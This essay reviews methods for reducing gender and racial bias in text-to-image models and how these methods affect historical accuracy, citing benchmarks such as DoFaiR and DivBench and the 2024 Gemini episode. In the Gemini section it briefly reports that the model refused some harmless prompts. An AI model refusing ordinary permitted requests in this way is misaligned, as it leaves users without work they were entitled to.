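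Chen and colleagues describe Fair Diffusion as a method that changes the prompt, but they probably ran the guided version, which needs additional noise estimates at every step. It added six seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3, against 0.06 seconds for FairFlow, and extra words in the prompt would add almost no time. The quality loss may come from moving the method to a new architecture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gaintseva and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion lowered the CLIP score only from 26.42 to 26.03, although they measured this on ordinary captions, not occupations.

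CLIP scores and quality ratings can also miss important changes. Park, Lee and colleagues used the prompt "face of successful man with his house" and found that when UCE and another method made the man Black or Indian, the house also became poorer or more run-down. The picture still matches the prompt, and a count of faces would show an improvement, but the correction has introduced a new stereotype.

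Entanglement-Free Attention works in the layers where the prompt's words influence each region of the picture. It picks a trait at random for each image, adds it as an extra word, and uses a small trained network to set where in the picture the word applies and how strongly. The network is trained with outlines of the people in the images so that it learns to leave the background unchanged.

To test whether debiasing changes the rest of the picture, researchers generated each picture with and without correction from the same noise and compared everything outside the person. For gender correction on prompts that included a setting, such as "in a hospital", the typical pixel difference was about 14% of the brightness range for UCE, 11% for fine-tuning and 3% for Entanglement-Free Attention. Entanglement-Free Attention had a gender bias of 0.06, about as low as chance allows with 160 images.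 It worked less well when the original model drew faces too unclear to locate.

The two methods that change weights, UCE and fine-tuning, also altered pictures with no people in them. On captions of such scenes, the FID between images from the gender-debiased model and the original was 11.65 for UCE and 1.92 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.23 for Entanglement-Free Attention.

### Requests with a date or place

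These papers mostly test present-day occupations, so any conclusion about a request such as "a London firefighter in 1900" is an inference from how the methods work.

A lookup table that contains "firefighter" would also match this prompt because the table ignores the date, and Fair Diffusion would then steer about half the images toward women. The prompt "a medieval pope" would pass through unchanged only if "pope" weren't in the table. Because the underlying model stays intact, however, an operator can add an exception or switch the steering off for one request.

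Fine-tuning doesn't rely on matching prompts to a table, so it can affect any prompt, including those that mention a place. Gender bias fell from 0.87 to 0.17 for "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep" and from 0.86 to 0.37 for "English writer and essayist". Neither prompt has a historically fixed answer, but the loss doesn't distinguish them from prompts that do. The word "woman" still determined the gender after fine-tuning because it specifies gender explicitly. A date only implies a gender, so it would probably have a weaker effect. The losses that preserve the scene could make the result more misleading by keeping the 1900 uniform and street while changing the person.

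In Shen and colleagues' version, an operator could unload the added weights and use the original model for historical requests. But the operator would then need a way to recognise those requests, which brings back the problem of the list.

EquiSteer, by Gaintseva and colleagues, partly addresses this problem. It steers the same kind of layers as Entanglement-Free Attention. At the first denoising step, it checks how strongly the model's internal activity already points toward "male" or "female", and it does not steer the image if the result is above a threshold. When prompts asked for a man, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced one more than 99% of the time with this check, compared with at most 73% without it. The researchers set the threshold using prompts that name the gender, so the check may not respond to a date in the prompt.

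Chen and colleagues suggest adjusting FairFlow's strength to keep images accurate for fact-sensitive requests, but they don't test this or explain how the system would identify such requests.

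## Keeping historically and factually specified requests accurate

Requests for pictures of people differ in which attributes they leave open. "A firefighter" states no gender or race, so a system can vary both. "A female firefighter" states gender and leaves the rest open. "A pope crowning an emperor" doesn't mention gender, but the facts determine it, as they do for named people and for many offices and historical events. The wording alone shows whether a request states an attribute, but recognising that the facts determine one takes historical knowledge, which a lookup table of occupations doesn't contain.

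### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app failed to keep historical images accurate. In early February, Google added image generation to the app with its Imagen 2 model. Users soon got racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, Vikings and US Founding Fathers, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. On 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

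The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for football players may want a range of people, but "a Black teacher in a classroom" or a historical scene should come out as requested. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

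Raghavan doesn't say what the tuning was. It could have been a system prompt that added words to requests, extra training, or both. A company can fix a system prompt quickly, but correcting the model's weights takes more training.

Tests of later Google models found the opposite problem. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) found that Imagen 3 rarely drew people from an inappropriate group but showed little variety on open requests. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested 1,600 images each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, all made with neutral prompts, and a classifier labelled more than 96% of the people white. So these models show no sign of a strong push for racial diversity. But the 2024 tuning was part of the app, and a test of the underlying model could miss similar tuning. Neither result shows what now determines whether Gemini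 varies the people it draws or follows history.

### Measuring the loss of accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark that measures how much a diversity intervention reduces accuracy. It tests demographic factuality, the agreement between the groups shown in an image and the groups that took part in the event. Each of its 756 entries (600 for race and 156 for gender) pairs a historical event with a role in it, and lists which groups took part and which were most numerous.

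GPT-4o generated the list of events and roles, which covers six continents and the years from 1700 to 2024. A program then collected Wikipedia passages about each one, and GPT-4o labelled the groups from those passages and cited its evidence. Wan and colleagues dropped entries that lacked evidence or whose role already named a gender. Two student volunteers checked 130 of the finished entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They mainly checked whether the passages supported the labels, so they could easily miss gaps in Wikipedia itself.

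For each entry, the generator gets a request for faces of representative people in that role. FairFace then assigns every face to one of two genders and one of seven racial groups. These are the two most useful scores:

$$\text{involved-group accuracy} = \frac{\text{groups correctly shown} + \text{groups correctly left out}}{\text{all groups}}$$

$$\text{excess diversity} = \frac{\text{groups shown} - \text{groups that took part}}{\text{all groups}}$$

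Suppose only White people took part in an event and the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. Of the seven racial groups, one is correctly present and four are correctly absent, so accuracy is 5/7. The picture shows two groups too many, so excess diversity is 2/7.

With a plain prompt, DALL-E 3 scored 64.9% for accuracy on race, getting about 4.5 of the seven groups right. With either of two diversity interventions, it scored about 56.5%, or about 4 groups right. The average picture had 1.3 surplus groups without an intervention and 2.0 or 2.2 with one, depending on which was used.

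The paper's headline figures, a 181.66% rise in excess diversity and an 11.03% fall in accuracy, make the changes seem more dramatic. The first figure averages four relative increases for DALL-E 3: 50% and 63% for race, and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large because the starting value was only 5.22%. In percentage points, the four increases range from 9 to 16. The 11.03% matches the fall in a single gender comparison, while the average fall across all four comparisons is 11.35%.

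The gender results have more serious problems. For one intervention, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores on all four of the paper's measures, to two decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the row feeds into the 181.66%. The excess diversity scores also look too high. By the published counts, women took part in 114 of the 156 gender entries, so a generator that drew both men and women every time would score only about 13%. The paper reports 21%. (The same counts have men taking part in 158 of the 156 entries, so the counts may be what is wrong.)

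The race results look sounder, but the accuracy score is a weak test. The average race entry involves only 2.3 of the seven groups, so most of the credit comes from leaving groups out, and a generator could do well by drawing very few. Based on the published counts, a generator that drew only White people for every event on every continent would get about 72%, higher than any method in the paper. Its excess diversity would be about −18%, so the two scores need to be read together.

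It's also unclear how much of the error comes from the interventions. DALL-E 3 was already inaccurate with the plain prompt, possibly in part because OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts for diversity was still active. And one of the interventions asked for people "from diverse racial groups", so a model could produce an inaccurate image by following instructions.

More diversity didn't always reduce accuracy. The interventions made the pictures more diverse for 54.7% of the race entries. Accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases and stayed the same or improved in the rest.

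### Supplying the facts

Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, keeps the diversity wording and adds a factual instruction. A language model first works out the racial or gender makeup of the people in the event, then writes this as an instruction for the image generator. One version relies on the language model's recall, while the other gives it passages from Wikipedia. For comparison, Wan and colleagues also tried telling the language model to think step by step.

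These are DALL-E 3's accuracy scores, in percent. "Order" is the request for diverse groups, and "appeal" is Bansal and colleagues' statement that anyone can hold the role.

| Prompt | Race, order | Race, appeal | Gender, order | Gender, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.9 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| With diversity wording | 56.6 | 56.4 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 64.8 | 62.9 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
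| Plus recalled facts | 66.1 | 60.9 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| Plus retrieved facts | 68.6 | 69.5 | 77.5 | 79.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning recovered most of the loss for race but not for gender. Wan and colleagues report that even when the reasoning correctly established that only men took part, the model could still plan to add women, because the diversity wording was still in the prompt. So the prompt also has to make clear that the facts take priority over diversity.

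Retrieved facts gave the best race scores, but the comparison favours this method because it searches Wikipedia with the same kind of queries that produced the benchmark's labels, and so retrieves much of the information behind them. Even so, it beat the plain prompt by only four or five points on race. The remaining errors could come from DALL-E 3 not following the instruction, from FairFace or from the labels.

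The method also needs a generator that can handle long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2 produced distorted faces when the prompts got longer, so Wan and colleagues tested the method only on DALL-E 3.

DoFaiR's biggest gap is that it has no open requests. Wan and colleagues say their method preserves diversity, but every entry has a documented answer, so the test can't show whether a request for "a firefighter" would still produce a useful range of people. If historical accuracy were the only goal, leaving out the diversity wording would achieve most of it.

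### Testing open and fixed requests together

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues address this gap with DivBench, which has 20 open prompts such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed gender such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race such as "viking". They generate 100 images for each prompt and measure precision and recall. Precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, so drawing both men and women as popes lowers it. Recall is the share of fitting groups that appear, so drawing only male farmers lowers it. Because both scores are defined over groups rather than images, one female pope in a hundred images would apparently lower precision as much as fifty would.

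Nearly all of the nine generators tested had high precision and low recall. Adobe Firefly was the exception, with the best recall but more inappropriate variety.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first, a simplified version of Fair Diffusion, steered images toward random groups regardless of the prompt. For the other two, they had the language model Llama 3 repeatedly complete a sentence about the gender and descent of, say, a pope's face, and took a majority vote. One method used the result to limit the steering, and the other used it to rewrite the prompt. They found that rewriting did best on both precision and recall, while random steering added inappropriate groups.

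This is the most direct evidence that a system can vary open requests and leave fixed ones alone. But the test has only 60 prompts, most of them a word or two long. Some of the labels are also doubtful. The list of prompts with a fixed race includes "Olympic medal winner" and also "roman legionary", although Rome recruited from across its empire.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, seem to point the other way, because they prove that accuracy and diversity trade off. Take a question with $k$ possible groups and one right answer. If a model gives the right answer a share $a$ of the time, its answers are most varied when the errors are spread evenly over the other groups. The diversity score, an entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, can then be at most

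$$g_k(a) = -\frac{a\log a + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}}{\log k}$$

With two genders, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47, and one that is always right scores 0. The proof is correct, but it only covers questions that have one right answer. A system could still always draw popes as men and split firefighters evenly between men and women, which is what people want from these methods.

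Their experiment also shows how easily "factual" can be stretched too far. They asked image generators for a portrait of a person representing, for example, the highest poverty rate in the United States, and counted only the group with that rate as correct. DALL-E 3 was right 58% of the time for gender and 30% for race, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing, and three other generators were close to guessing. I don't think a low score on this test is a failure.

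A group can have the highest poverty rate even though most poor people belong to other groups, so no single portrait of a poor person is the correct one. A request for such a portrait is better treated as leaving the person's group open.

### Editing the prompt's embedding

FairImagen, the method of Fu and colleagues, doesn't classify requests at all. It removes gender or race from the embedding of every prompt before the image forms, using directions learned from a small set of labelled prompts such as "a lady playing computer". It chooses which directions to keep by solving

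$$\min_{P^\top P = I}\; -\mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \Sigma_X P) + \lambda\,\lVert BP\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $P$ are the directions to keep, $\Sigma_X$ describes how the training embeddings vary, and $B$ summarises the embeddings of each group. The first term favours directions along which prompts differ a lot, since those carry most of the meaning. The second penalises directions that separate the groups, with weight $\lambda$. A new embedding $E$ becomes $PP^\top E$, which removes its components outside the kept directions.

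On its own, this made people look too neutral, so FairImagen also adds a random push along the gender direction. In one example, a male firefighter had a beard with the push and was clean-shaven without it.

On Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen raised gender fairness from 0.167 to 0.560 and lowered the CLIP score from 0.785 to 0.771. A later test was less favourable. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as a baseline for their own fine-tuning method. Race fairness, pooled over 200 occupations, rose only from 0.494 to 0.516, while a CLIP-based score for prompt match fell from 0.222 to 0.152. (Their own method aims for an even split between groups, which they say doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.)

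Fu and colleagues used the prompts "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith" to test whether FairImagen preserves historical accuracy. The people in the images stayed mostly male, whereas inserting a trait into each prompt produced female blacksmiths. Fu and colleagues conclude that FairImagen adapts to the prompt's intended meaning.

A simpler explanation is that the projection removes only part of the association. "The Pope" also brings in vestments and the faces of real popes, which the generator presumably still links to men afterward. The method doesn't check whether a link is true, so an equally strong stereotype about a modern job could survive too. The blacksmith is also a poor test of accuracy, because some medieval women worked as smiths.

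The test covers only gender, although Gemini's best-known errors were about race. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may distort prompts with strong historical or cultural ties.

### How unmodified models depict the past

Turning debiasing off for historical requests wouldn't guarantee accurate pictures. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with three unmodified models (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell). Their prompts combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century".

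The requested period strongly affected the pictures' style but had less effect on their content. For the 17th century, 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures looked like engravings. However, the models put headphones in 18th-century scenes and a laptop in a 1930s scene. An automated check flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s. These rates are approximate because the check agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

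The models also produced images whose gender and racial proportions looked wrong for the period. FLUX.1 showed too many men cooking, and too many women in education in the 17th and 18th centuries. The images generally overrepresented white people, though less so for the 21st century.

These comparisons rely on GPT-4o's estimates of who did each activity, not on historical records. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the estimates against real data for three categories, going back to the 19th century, and found an average error of under five percentage points. That data covered gender and continent but not race, so the race estimates are unchecked. The prompts also don't name a place, so "a person farming in the 17th century" could be almost anywhere. The results are better evidence that the models follow stereotypes about activities than that any particular racial mix is wrong.

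### When the facts don't give one answer

Historical records are often incomplete. DoFaiR leaves out events without evidence, so its scores are of little use in predicting how well retrieval would work for a poorly documented village or trade. Women may have worked in a medieval workshop even if Wikipedia doesn't mention them. When a language model has to turn such a gap into an instruction, the result may be a guess stated as fact.

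In other cases, good records describe a mixed population. If 5% of a ship's crew were Black, a picture of five randomly chosen sailors would include no Black sailors about 77% of the time. DoFaiR would penalize each of those pictures because it counts a group as involved no matter how small it was. As with gender balance, accuracy here can only be judged over a whole batch of pictures, and the natural target is proportional representation based on figures from the period.

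Users may also want a scene that never happened. "A female pope" specifies the gender, so by Raghavan's standard the system should draw a woman. Fact-Augmented Intervention could get this wrong, because it adds the historical makeup to the prompt without checking whether the user wants something different. Wan and colleagues removed entries that named a gender, so they didn't test such conflicts. Refusing the request would also be a mistake, as it was when Gemini refused some prompts.

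Accuracy is harder to maintain when the user only hints at a departure from the historical record. Someone who asks for the Founding Fathers as cast in the musical *Hamilton* wants mostly non-white actors, but a system that looks up the historical figures would retrieve facts about the founders instead of the cast.
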